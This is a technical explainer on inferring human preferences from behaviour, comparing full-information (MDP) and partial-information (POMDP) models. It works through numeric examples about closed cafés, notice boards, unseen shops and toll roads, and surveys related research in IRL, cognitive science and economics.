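# Inferring preferences from behaviour: modelling people as fully informed (MDP) or partly informed (POMDP) agents

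## Two models of what a person knows

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Computer scientists mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a numerical value to each state of the world or each action, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL instead infers the reward function from the behaviour. Here, "the person" is the human whose behaviour supplies the data (many papers write "expert", "demonstrator" or "agent"), and "the observer" is the researcher or algorithm doing the inferring.

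*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two reasons for wanting to know someone's reward function to an early paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The first is to model how humans and animals learn, and the second is to give a machine a goal so that it can do well at a task nobody has managed to specify by hand. Reward functions also remain useful when circumstances change. If a road closes, a record of someone's old route is not much use, but we can still use their preferences about time and tolls to find a new one.

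Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences by itself. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe Harold, who leaves his dorm room on a Sunday for the campus library, which is closed. He probably wants a book and wrongly thinks the library opens on Sundays. But perhaps he is almost sure it is closed and needs the book so badly that a slim chance is worth the walk. Or, if he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. Each explanation pairs a belief with a desire, and the walk looks the same in all of them. So the observer has to assume something about what Harold knows before treating the walk as evidence of what he wants.

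Most work assumes either that the person sees the true state of the world, or that they have only partial information about it and act on their beliefs about it.

### The full-information model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a sequential decision problem in which the decision-maker always sees the current state. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
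- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they are.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the discount factor $\gamma$ can be read as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier history doesn't help predict it.

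In an MDP, the decision-maker can be uncertain about what will happen next. A driver, for example, may not know whether the next light will turn red. But the decision-maker always knows the current state, because they have what Kaelbling and colleagues call "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, assuming the best choices from then on:

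$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest $Q^*$. People don't, so most work assumes softmax choice (also called Boltzmann choice), under which better actions are more likely but never certain:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{\alpha\, Q^*(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\alpha\, Q^*(s,a')\}}.$$

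The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\alpha = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\alpha$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions is better by one unit of value, a person with $\alpha = 1$ takes it 73% of the time and a person with $\alpha = 3$ takes it 95% of the time. Some papers write $\beta$ for $\alpha$, and others divide by a temperature, so that a larger number means more random choices.

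Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), turned this into a method of inference. The observer begins with a prior $P(R)$ over possible reward functions, watches a sequence of states and actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid s_{0:n}, a_{0:n}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{i=0}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

Suppose a person chooses between two photos, and the observer considers only two hypotheses, that the person likes the left one better by one unit or the right one better by one unit. With even prior odds and $\alpha = 1$, one pick of the left photo moves the first hypothesis to 73%. Three picks in a row move it to 95%. Most real problems have far more hypotheses, and for each one the observer must solve the person's planning problem afresh to get $Q^*$, which is where the computing time goes. (The softmax denominator also depends on $R$, so it doesn't cancel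 when the observer compares two reward functions.)

To justify the product in that formula, Ramachandran and Amir require that the person's policy, the rule taking states to actions, stay the same over time and not depend on what the person did or observed at earlier steps. This assumption is harmless for someone who sees the whole state, because earlier observations add no information. A person who walks up a street, reads a notice and walks back down violates it, unless the state includes whether they have read the notice.

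*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes three common models of behaviour. One is a softmax over $Q^*$, and another assumes the person is exactly optimal. The third, soft-optimal behaviour, is also a softmax, but over values that include a bonus for randomness in later choices. Under each model, a set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. If the person is assumed to be exactly optimal, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every action is then optimal. This is one reason to infer a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

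### The partial-information model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all the parts of the MDP and takes away the clear view of the state. In its place the person gets:

- a set of possible observations;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in state $s'$;
- an initial belief $b_0$, the probabilities the person gives to the possible states at the start.

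The person now acts on a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to every state. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

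Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor with four cells in a row and a goal in cell 3. The walker can recognise the goal on arrival, but the other cells look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the walker in place. The walker starts with equal belief in the three cells that are not the goal, then tries to move east twice and does not see the goal either time.

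| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, again no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The walker has now seen nothing of interest twice and is fairly confident of being at the east end. Often the hidden fact does not change, such as whether a library is open today. The sum is then unnecessary, and the person only reweights each possibility by how well it predicts what they have seen. Baker and colleagues use this simpler form.

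The belief summarises everything in the person's history that bears on the present state, so nothing else from the past would help them choose. That makes it possible to treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its average under the belief, and each observation leads to a new belief, $b_{a,o}$:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big].$$

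Now suppose that every observation reveals the state exactly. The belief then always puts probability 1 on the true state, so the first sum reduces to $R(s,a)$, and with probability $T(s,a,s')$ the next belief puts probability 1 on $s'$. This gives the ordinary MDP equation. The full-information model is therefore the special case of the partial-information model in which the person's belief is always certain and correct. It excludes someone who is wrongly certain that the library is open, just as it excludes someone who has no idea whether it is open.

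Kaelbling and colleagues admit that a reward defined on beliefs looks odd, as if an agent could gain reward just by believing that it is somewhere nice. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the average reward under the belief is also the true expected reward. This assumption is reasonable for a robot whose engineer gave it the right map, but it is much stronger for a person, whose initial belief may well be false. Baker and colleagues explicitly allow for false initial beliefs. The equation then describes the reward a person expects, which can be far from the reward they get.

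The biggest practical difference between the models is that a POMDP agent has reasons to gather information. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and a person may open only one. At even odds, the choice is worth 5 to them on average. Knowing the right door would make it worth 10, so they should be willing to pay up to 5 to look first. If they are already 90% confident, looking is worth at most 1. This amount is called the value of information, which is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before choosing. A POMDP needs no special machinery to account for it, because it treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way (most do some of both). A person in an MDP already knows which door is right, so they would never pay to look. An observer who uses the full-information model and sees someone pay must therefore treat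 the payment as noise or infer that the person enjoys looking for its own sake.

Bayesian inference carries over, with more unknowns. The observer sees the states and the actions but usually neither the starting belief nor the observations that reached the person, and so has to infer the belief jointly with the reward while summing over what the person might have noticed:

$$P(R, b_0 \mid s_{0:n}, a_{0:n}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,P(b_0)\sum_{o_{1:n}} \prod_{t=1}^{n} O(s_t,a_{t-1},o_t)\prod_{t=0}^{n} P(a_t \mid b_t, R).$$

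Here $b_t$ is the belief that the update rule produces from $b_0$, the actions and the observations up to time $t$, and the last factor is softmax choice again, with the value of an action now depending on the belief. (Writing $P(R)P(b_0)$ treats wants and starting beliefs as independent, which rules out wishful thinking from the outset.)

### Whose view is partial

"Partial observability" has two meanings in this literature. In the sense that matters here, the person cannot see the state, as when Harold doesn't know that the library is shut. In the other sense, the observer cannot see everything the person did. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) treat the two problems separately in their survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, and note that IRL usually assumes that the person sees the full world state.

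*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) deals with information missing on the observer's side. A robot learns to sort onions by watching an expert, but its view is sometimes blocked and its perception is noisy the rest of the time. The method sums over what could have happened in the gaps. The expert may still see the onions perfectly well, and an MDP remains a good model of the expert. Filling gaps in the recording doesn't change the expert's decision problem. Modelling a person as acting on a belief does, and so changes which actions count as sensible. A method for handling gaps in the observer's data therefore won't account for gaps in the person's knowledge, or vice versa, though an observer can face both problems at once.

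Some researchers also use a POMDP to model the robot observing the human. The hidden state is then the reward function, and the robot chooses actions partly to learn what the human wants. Osa and colleagues describe one such scheme, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human knows the reward and the robot does not. A paper that uses a POMDP can therefore still assume a fully informed human.

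### Where the question came from

Russell's 1998 statement of the IRL problem listed three inputs: the agent's behaviour, a model of the environment, and measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. Researchers dropped the third when they formulated the problem as an MDP, which assumes that the agent senses its environment perfectly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) reviewed the main algorithms of the preceding decade and found that most of them implied an "omniscient agent", an assumption they thought was often too strong in practice. They extended two of those algorithms to POMDPs.

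Psychologists arrived at the same approach while trying to explain how people read each other's minds. Baker and colleagues' Bayesian theory of mind models an observer who treats the person being watched as a POMDP planner. The observer assumes that the person updates their beliefs on what they see by Bayes' rule (rational belief) and plans well given those beliefs, up to softmax noise (rational action). The observer then inverts this model to infer the person's beliefs and desires together. In a test with volunteers, the model's inferences were closer to the volunteers' own than those of a version that assumed the person was fully informed. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same basic structure to model a player hunting for keys in closed boxes, with a choice among four goals in place of the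 reward function.

A 2017 essay by the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans made the choice between the models a question about learning human values. Russell and others had proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn what people value, and Steinhardt and Evans asked what happens when the observer's model of the person is wrong. They say an MDP is enough for narrow tasks, such as picking a favourite photo from a display. In most real-world tasks, they argue, people have limited information that changes as they go, so the observer needs a POMDP or a model of someone still learning how the world works. They support this with examples but don't measure how often real tasks fall into each group. The photo example suggests that a task is narrow in this sense only if the person can see everything that bears on the choice. Choosing between two sealed boxes would be just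 as small a task but would still need a POMDP.

An observer can overestimate or underestimate what a person knows. If the observer underestimates it, a sensible plan can look irrational. For example, a driver who hears a traffic report and leaves the motorway two junctions early seems to be wasting time, or to like back roads, to an observer who missed the report. A full-information model can make this error because it assumes the person knows only the states the observer thought to include. If traffic is not among them, the model cannot represent the driver's reason. A partial-information model has the same weakness, and its observation function may also understate what the person could see.

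If a person knows less than the observer thinks, the observer may conclude that they don't value something they merely failed to get. This is the characteristic risk of the full-information model. For example, if someone sets off for a café without knowing it has already closed, an observer using this model would infer that they wanted a walk.

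## The same behaviour read under each model: a worked example

The closed café example comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who describe it briefly and without numbers. The numbers here are invented to show how much the two models' conclusions can differ.

The observer knows that the café is shut. Each leg of walking costs the person 1 in effort, and the observer considers two hypotheses about what they want:

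- **C (coffee):** a coffee is worth 4, and walking is worth nothing in itself.
- **W (walking):** a coffee is worth nothing, and each leg of walking is worth 2.

The observer starts with even odds. The person makes softmax choices with $\alpha = 2$, staying put is worth 0, and each choice counts for its own payoff only, so the person doesn't think ahead to later legs. When there are two options, softmax choice depends only on the difference in value between them, $d$:

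$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}.$$

When one of two options is better by 1, the person therefore chooses it with probability 0.881 and the other with probability 0.119.

### Step 1: the person sets out

Under the full-information model, the person knows the café is shut. If they want coffee, setting out is worth −1, because they spend the effort and get nothing, so they do it with probability 0.119. If they like walking, it is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and they do it with probability 0.881. Bayes' rule then gives

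$$P(W \mid \text{sets out}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.119} = 0.881.$$

The observer is now 88% sure that the person likes walking. (The posterior matches the likelihood only because 0.881 and 0.119 happen to add up to 1.)

Now suppose the person is 80% confident that the café is open. If they want coffee, setting out is worth 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 to them, and they do it with probability 0.988. Someone who likes walking doesn't care whether the café is open, so they still set out with probability 0.881. The posterior for C is 0.988 / (0.988 + 0.881), or 53%.

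The same step out of the door lowered the probability of C to 12% under one model and raised it to 53% under the other. The observer started at even odds, so the rise to 53% is small. Setting out is only weak evidence for coffee, because a keen walker would probably have set out too. Even if hypothesis C made the trip certain, its posterior would be only 1 / (1 + 0.881), or 53%.

The person's belief works like a dial. If they think the café is open with probability $p$, a coffee lover values the trip at $4p - 1$:

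| Belief that the café is open | Value of setting out under C | Probability of setting out under C | Posterior for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.119 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.881 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.988 | 53% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.998 | 53% |

At 0, the dial reproduces the MDP answer, since the person's belief is then certain and correct. At 0.5, the coffee is worth 2 on average, which is exactly what a walker gets from the leg. Both hypotheses then predict the step equally well and the observer learns nothing from it. Below 0.5 the step is evidence for walking, and above 0.5 it is weak evidence for coffee. (Only the product of belief and reward affects the choice, so a coffee worth 6.4 at a belief of 0.5 would give the same result as one worth 4 at 0.8.)

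When the dial is at 0, the person knows the café is shut, so they lose 1 by going there whether a coffee is worth 4 to them or 400. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports the same pattern when preferences and beliefs are inferred together. In its example, a person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the area is closed. If the person strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, the route is most plausible if they love noodles. If they didn't believe it was open, how much they like noodles doesn't affect how plausible the route is.

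So a full-information observer can't learn how much someone wants a thing that isn't available. In the café example, the person's behaviour is evidence about their taste for walking. The observer seems to learn that the person doesn't want coffee, but only because each hypothesis ties a taste for coffee to a taste for walking.

### Step 2: the person turns back

At the café, the person sees the "closed" sign and turns back instead of walking on. Walking another leg scores −1, plus 2 for someone who likes walking. Turning back scores 0 because the person has to walk home eventually either way.

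Both models make the same predictions about this choice, because the person now knows the café is shut. A coffee lover has no reason to go further and turns back with probability 0.881, while a keen walker usually carries on and turns back with probability only 0.119. Turning back therefore favours C by about 7.4 to 1.

The observer starts this second step with different odds under each model. Under the full-information model, setting out had favoured W by 7.4 to 1, so the two pieces of evidence cancel and the posterior returns to 50%. Under the partial-information model, setting out had favoured C by about 1.12 to 1. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 8.3 to 1, so the posterior for C rises to 89%.

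The probability of the whole episode shows how well each model explains it:

| | Both actions under C | Both actions under W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105 | 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Partial information, belief 0.8 | 0.988 × 0.881 = 0.870 | 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 | 0.488 |

Under full information, both explanations involve a mistake, because someone who wanted coffee should never have set out and someone who wanted a walk should not have turned back. The partial-information model can explain the behaviour without a mistake: the person wanted coffee, thought they could get it and went home when they found they couldn't. On average, the episode is about 4.6 times as likely under this model as under full information, and an observer could use such a likelihood ratio to choose between the models.

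Those figures assume the observer knows that the person's belief was 0.8. If the observer instead treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior for C is 45% after the person sets out and 86% after they turn back. So the observer can draw the right conclusion from the reversal without knowing the belief precisely, as long as the model allows for the person having a belief.

The full-information posterior is more sensitive to the numbers chosen, and it returns to exactly 50% because they are round. If the person had counted the walk home when deciding whether to set out, the trip would have been worth −2 to a coffee lover who knew the café was shut and +2 to a walker. After the reversal, the full-information observer would still be 88% sure of W, while the partial-information observer would be 87% sure of C, hardly different from before.

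In practice an observer often has to infer $\alpha$ too. If the observer assumes that the person is fully informed, the episode is most likely at $\alpha = 0$, where the person chooses by coin toss and the two actions together have probability 0.25, which is higher than 0.105. But coin tosses carry no information about preferences. Steinhardt and Evans show a similar effect in a simulation where Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes that she plans well is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate returns almost to where it started, because the observer now attributes all her behaviour to noise.

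Baker and colleagues showed that an observer can infer a wish for something that never appears. In their example, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck but walks past it to look at a parking spot behind a building. The student finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one, so the student evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese. But the student had no reason to walk past the Korean truck if it was the favourite, so the student was probably hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't on campus that day. An observer who assumed the student was fully informed would have to treat the detour as a mistake and could learn nothing from it about the student's liking for Mexican food.

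Sixteen volunteers watched scenes like this one and rated how much each student liked each truck. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the partial-information model's and 0.67 with the full-information model's. The full-information model still did fairly well because people often end up at something they like. The experiment measures agreement with human judgement but can't test whether the inferred preferences are correct, because the students were cartoon figures with no actual preferences.

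Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, gave a version of this puzzle to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. A person passes a Chinese restaurant, walks on until they can see that a Japanese one is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese. Each of 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes had a prior of 5%. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave a probability of only 1.2% to the best-fitting hypothesis, that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese second. When the researchers had it work through what the person could see and how likely each move was under each hypothesis, the probability rose to 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person took the same path, this procedure gave the hypothesis 0.3%. GPT-4o is too old for its direct answers to be a guide to current models, but the comparison shows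 how much the inferred preference depends on tracking what the person knew.

### Paying to look

In the café example, the person learns the truth by accident. People also go out of their way to learn things, and the MDP and POMDP readings of that behaviour differ even more.

Suppose a person has time to visit one shop. Shop A is always open and is worth 2. Shop B is worth 5, but the person thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that it is open. Going straight to B is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, the same as going to A. A notice board down the road shows whether B is open today. After reading it, the person can go to B if it is open and to A if it isn't, which is worth

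$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 3.2.$$

The value of information is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, so the person should be willing to spend up to 1.2 in money or effort to read the board.

The board's value depends on the person's belief. If they think B is open with probability $q$, reading the board first is worth $2 + 3q$ and choosing without it is worth 2 or $5q$, whichever is larger. The difference is the value of the board, and it is largest at $q = 0.4$, where the person is indifferent between the shops. It falls to 0.3 at $q = 0.1$, because they will almost certainly go to A anyway, and to 0.2 at $q = 0.9$, because they will almost certainly go to B.

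*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) traces this way of valuing information to work by Howard in 1966. The person never expects to do worse by receiving free information, since they can always ignore it and act as they would have anyway. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) gives a short proof based on this observation.

Arora and colleagues also give an example of a robot that plans as if it knew the state. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door is worth 100, opening the tiger's door is worth 0, and listening takes 1 off the total but reveals where the tiger is. Listening first is therefore worth 99, while guessing is worth 50 on average. The robot considers only what it would do in each known state, so it never listens and ends up guessing.

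An observer who uses the full-information model makes the same mistake in reverse. Suppose that reading the notice board costs 0.5, and that the person takes account of the choice of shop that follows. Under the partial-information model, reading it first is worth 2.7, against 2 for going straight to either shop. With $\alpha = 2$, the person reads the board 67% of the time. Under the full-information model, they already know whether B is open, so the detour just wastes 0.5, and they make it about 27% of the time. (The rate is that high only because 0.5 is a small mistake for this person.)

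If the person reads the board on two days out of three, the full-information observer can match that rate only by wrongly assuming that the person likes the board. The assumed liking has to be worth about 0.86, enough to make the detour rewarding in itself.

The invented liking for reading the notice board fits the data, but it leads to wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose shop B closes for good and everyone knows it. The board is now useless, so the partial-information model predicts that the person will read it only 27% of the time, while the full-information model still predicts 67%. An assistant that relied on the invented liking might plan the person's route past the board for no benefit.

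However, some people like finding things out for its own sake. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. Participants could choose to see cards that revealed the result early, at a price of 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents out of any winnings. The information couldn't change the result or help them with any other decision. In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative cards in 44% of trials and gave up about 2.9% of their available winnings to do so. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early.

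A standard POMDP doesn't predict this behaviour any better than an MDP does, because the information has no effect on later choices. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of Bennett and colleagues' 40 participants better than a model without that dislike. So an observer shouldn't assume that everyone who reads a notice board is using it to choose a shop. Watching people who are already sure about B can help, because the board can't change their choice. Someone who reads it only to choose a shop should lose interest, but someone who enjoys reading it should carry on.

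When a person doesn't look at the board, they may not care about shop B, or reading the board may be more trouble than the observer thinks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) infers information costs as well as preferences. Its method looks for every combination of the two that fits the person's choices, so it returns a set of answers instead of one.

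Asking works like looking, since it takes a little time and gives the person an observation. The observer can learn more from a question, because its wording often shows what the person doesn't know. Someone who asks a passer-by whether B is open today is unsure whether it is, and probably has some use for the answer.

### Passing over something never seen

Sometimes people don't look because they don't know there is anything to find. Suppose a third shop, D, is around the corner and always open, but the person has never heard of it. They go to A, which is worth 2 to them. The observer wants to know whether D is worth 6 to them or only 1.

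If the person knew about D and it was worth 6, they would choose A over it about once in 3,000 trips. If they knew about D and it was worth 1, they would choose A 88% of the time. An observer who assumes the person is fully informed, and sees a single trip to A, concludes that D is worth 1 at odds of about 2,600 to 1. Suppose instead that the observer allows a 50% chance that the person doesn't know D exists and would go to A regardless. The odds then drop to less than 2 to 1, so the trip is only weak evidence about D's value.

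A POMDP can represent this ignorance as a low probability that D exists, but not as a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so the person would still not believe it exists even while standing in front of the shop. Many researchers who work with shopping data use a simpler approach, modelling which options a person noticed separately from which ones they like.

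Recommendation systems constantly need this distinction. They often learn from clicks, and many methods treat an unclicked item as one the user didn't like, even though users of a large catalogue never see most of the items they don't click. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) deals with this by alternating between estimating what each user likes and estimating what each user has seen.

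The same mistake can distort estimates of other preferences. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019) points out that if shoppers don't know about a cheap product, a researcher who assumes they saw every price may conclude that they hardly care about price, or that they find inspecting products very burdensome.

Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, studied how households chose their deductibles, the amount they must pay themselves after a loss, for two kinds of car insurance. Households could choose from 30 combinations, and a lower deductible cost more. A household that never considered a high deductible can look as if it is paying extra for safety. Barseghyan and Molinari argue that standard models of choice often can't reproduce what people buy, even with random errors added, whereas models that allow for overlooked options can.

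An observer can answer some questions without knowing what people noticed. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, discuss a new fuel-efficient car that sells badly. Buyers may not value fuel efficiency, or they may not know about the car. The two economists prove that a researcher doesn't need to know which explanation is right to work out how much a price change helps or hurts buyers. For that purpose, the researcher can treat an option someone never considers as one they dislike.

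The result holds only if each person keeps considering the same options when prices change. It therefore doesn't help with questions such as whether an advertisement would sell more of the cars, since the advertisement works by changing what people consider. An assistant faces the same problem when it suggests something a person hasn't chosen before, because it has to determine whether they rejected it or never saw it.

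The table gives the usual reading of each kind of behaviour, assuming the world doesn't change while the person is acting. Even a fully informed person may turn back if a road floods ahead of them.

| Behaviour | Full-information model: prediction | Full-information model: inference | Partial-information model: prediction | Partial-information model: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted trip | Rare, unless the person enjoys the trip | The person likes the trip itself | Common when the person wrongly expects to get something | The person may have wanted what they expected to find |
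| Reversal | Rare, because the person learns nothing on the way | At least one of the moves was a mistake | Common after bad news | The person wanted what turned out to be missing |
| Looking or asking | Only by mistake | The person likes looking or asking | Common when the answer could change a choice by enough to cover the cost | The person is unsure, and the choice matters to them |
| Passing over a better option never seen | Rare | The person doesn't value the option | Common when the person doesn't suspect that the option exists | Little or nothing about what the option is worth to them |

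## Fitting the full-information model, and the errors it makes

In the examples so far, the observer compared two or three hypotheses about what a person wants. Real data sets can contain millions of choices, and the reward function can have many unknown parts, so the observer needs a way to search for the reward function that best fits the data. The full-information model makes this search fairly easy, which is much of its appeal.

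### The fitting procedure

The observer works through five steps:

1. List the states. A state has to include everything that matters to the choice, such as which junction a driver has reached and where they are going.
2. Estimate the transition function from data. The simplest way is to count. If drivers who turned onto a bridge met a queue on 30 days out of 200, the estimated probability of a queue is 0.15.
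3. Pick a trial reward function and solve the person's planning problem for it.
4. Compute how likely the person would be to take each action in each state, and multiply these probabilities over all the choices in the data. The product is the likelihood.
5. Adjust the reward function in the direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

To keep the search manageable, many researchers write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R_\theta(s,a) = \sum_k \theta_k \phi_k(s,a)$. For a driver, the features might be minutes on the road and tolls paid, and the weights $\theta_k$ are the preferences to be estimated.

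Step 3 commonly uses the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a \exp\{\alpha\, Q(s,a)\}.$$

This is the ordinary MDP equation with the maximum replaced by a smoothed version. The smoothed maximum is always a little higher than the value of the best action, and the gap is widest when several actions are about equally good. The observer starts from any guess at $V$, puts it into the first equation, gets a new $V$ from the second, and repeats until $V$ stops changing. Step 4 is then the softmax with $Q$ in place of $Q^*$.

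In step 5, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is proportional to the total amount of that feature in the data minus the amount the model predicts. If drivers pay fewer tolls than the model predicts, fitting increases their estimated dislike of tolls until the two totals match.

For example, suppose some drivers commute between the same two places. The observer already knows from other trips that ten minutes of driving lowers their utility by 1, on a scale where $\alpha = 1$, and wants to estimate $\theta$, their dislike of paying a toll. The toll road takes 20 minutes. The other route reaches a second junction after 10 minutes, and from there either of two lanes leads to work in another 20 minutes.

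Each lane is worth −2, so (without discounting) the second junction is worth $\log(e^{-2} + e^{-2}) = -1.31$. The back way is therefore worth −2.31 in total, and the toll road is worth $-2 - \theta$. If the drivers didn't mind tolls ($\theta = 0$), the model would predict that they take the toll road on 58% of trips. Suppose they actually take it on 30%. The observer raises $\theta$ until the prediction falls to 30%, which happens at $\theta = 1.15$. So the drivers seem willing to drive an extra 11 or 12 minutes to avoid the toll.

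The estimate depends on the planning equation. Ramachandran and Amir's method uses the ordinary maximum, under which the second junction is worth exactly −2. The same 30% would then give $\theta = 1.85$, or more than 18 minutes. Under the soft equation, having two lanes to choose from raises the second junction's value, so a weaker dislike of tolls is enough to explain why drivers go that way.

### Two explanations for the same randomness

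Economists have fitted almost the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. They mostly want the reward function so they can predict the effect of an untried policy, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pranjal Rawat and John Rust compare dynamic discrete choice with maximum-entropy IRL, which finds the most random behaviour whose average features match the data. The two fields started from different assumptions but arrived at the same soft Bellman equation and softmax probabilities.

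The three versions differ in where the randomness comes from. In the economists' version, each action carries an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that the person sees before choosing and the observer never sees. The person then takes the best action every time. If these extra rewards follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choices. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person has no hidden reasons and prefers to vary what they do. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the randomness is error.

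In the commuting example, an economist would say that a driver at the second junction can see which lane is better today, perhaps because a delivery van is blocking the other. The smoothed maximum was 0.69 higher than the value of either lane. On this view, that difference is the driver's average gain from picking the better lane, equivalent to about seven minutes. Someone who thinks the drivers choose between the lanes by mistake would say that the second lane is worth nothing to them.

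When a driver takes the slower road, the data can look the same whether they have a reason the observer can't see or have made a mistake. An assistant should leave them alone if they have a reason, but a suggestion would help if they have made a mistake.

So the economists' "fully informed" person usually knows more than the observer. This partly answers the earlier worry about the driver who leaves the motorway early after hearing a traffic report, because the hidden reward can stand in for a reason the observer failed to list. But the standard model draws a new $\varepsilon$ independently at every step, and a traffic report affects every junction for the rest of the journey. Rawat and Rust say that researchers adopt this restriction mainly to keep the computation manageable. The restricted model can account for momentary private information, but not for a lasting belief, whether true or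 false.

### Knowing the odds as well as the state

Step 2 estimates what tends to happen after each action, and step 3 uses those same estimates as the person's expectations. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. It is separate from the assumption that the person sees the current state. A driver may know which junction they have reached and still think the bridge is blocked half the time, when the true figure is 15%.

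Some newer "model-free" methods skip step 2. They learn directly from records of a state, an action and the state that followed, without estimating a transition function. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations. They use what happened after each action in place of what the person thought would happen.

One application they describe, by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), concerns readers who decide whether to continue with a story sold in instalments. The method uses the text of the chapters, so the researchers don't have to model what readers expect to come next. If readers consistently expected better chapters than they got, this kind of fit would tend to account for their continued reading by overestimating how much they enjoyed the chapters they had.

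### Cost and scale

One sweep through the soft Bellman equation takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ arithmetic operations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states, because the computer has to consider every possible next state for each action in each state. With 4 actions and 10,000 states, that is 400 million operations, which a modern computer can do quickly. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$ or less, so about 135 sweeps are enough to reduce it a thousandfold at $\gamma = 0.95$, and nearly 700 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

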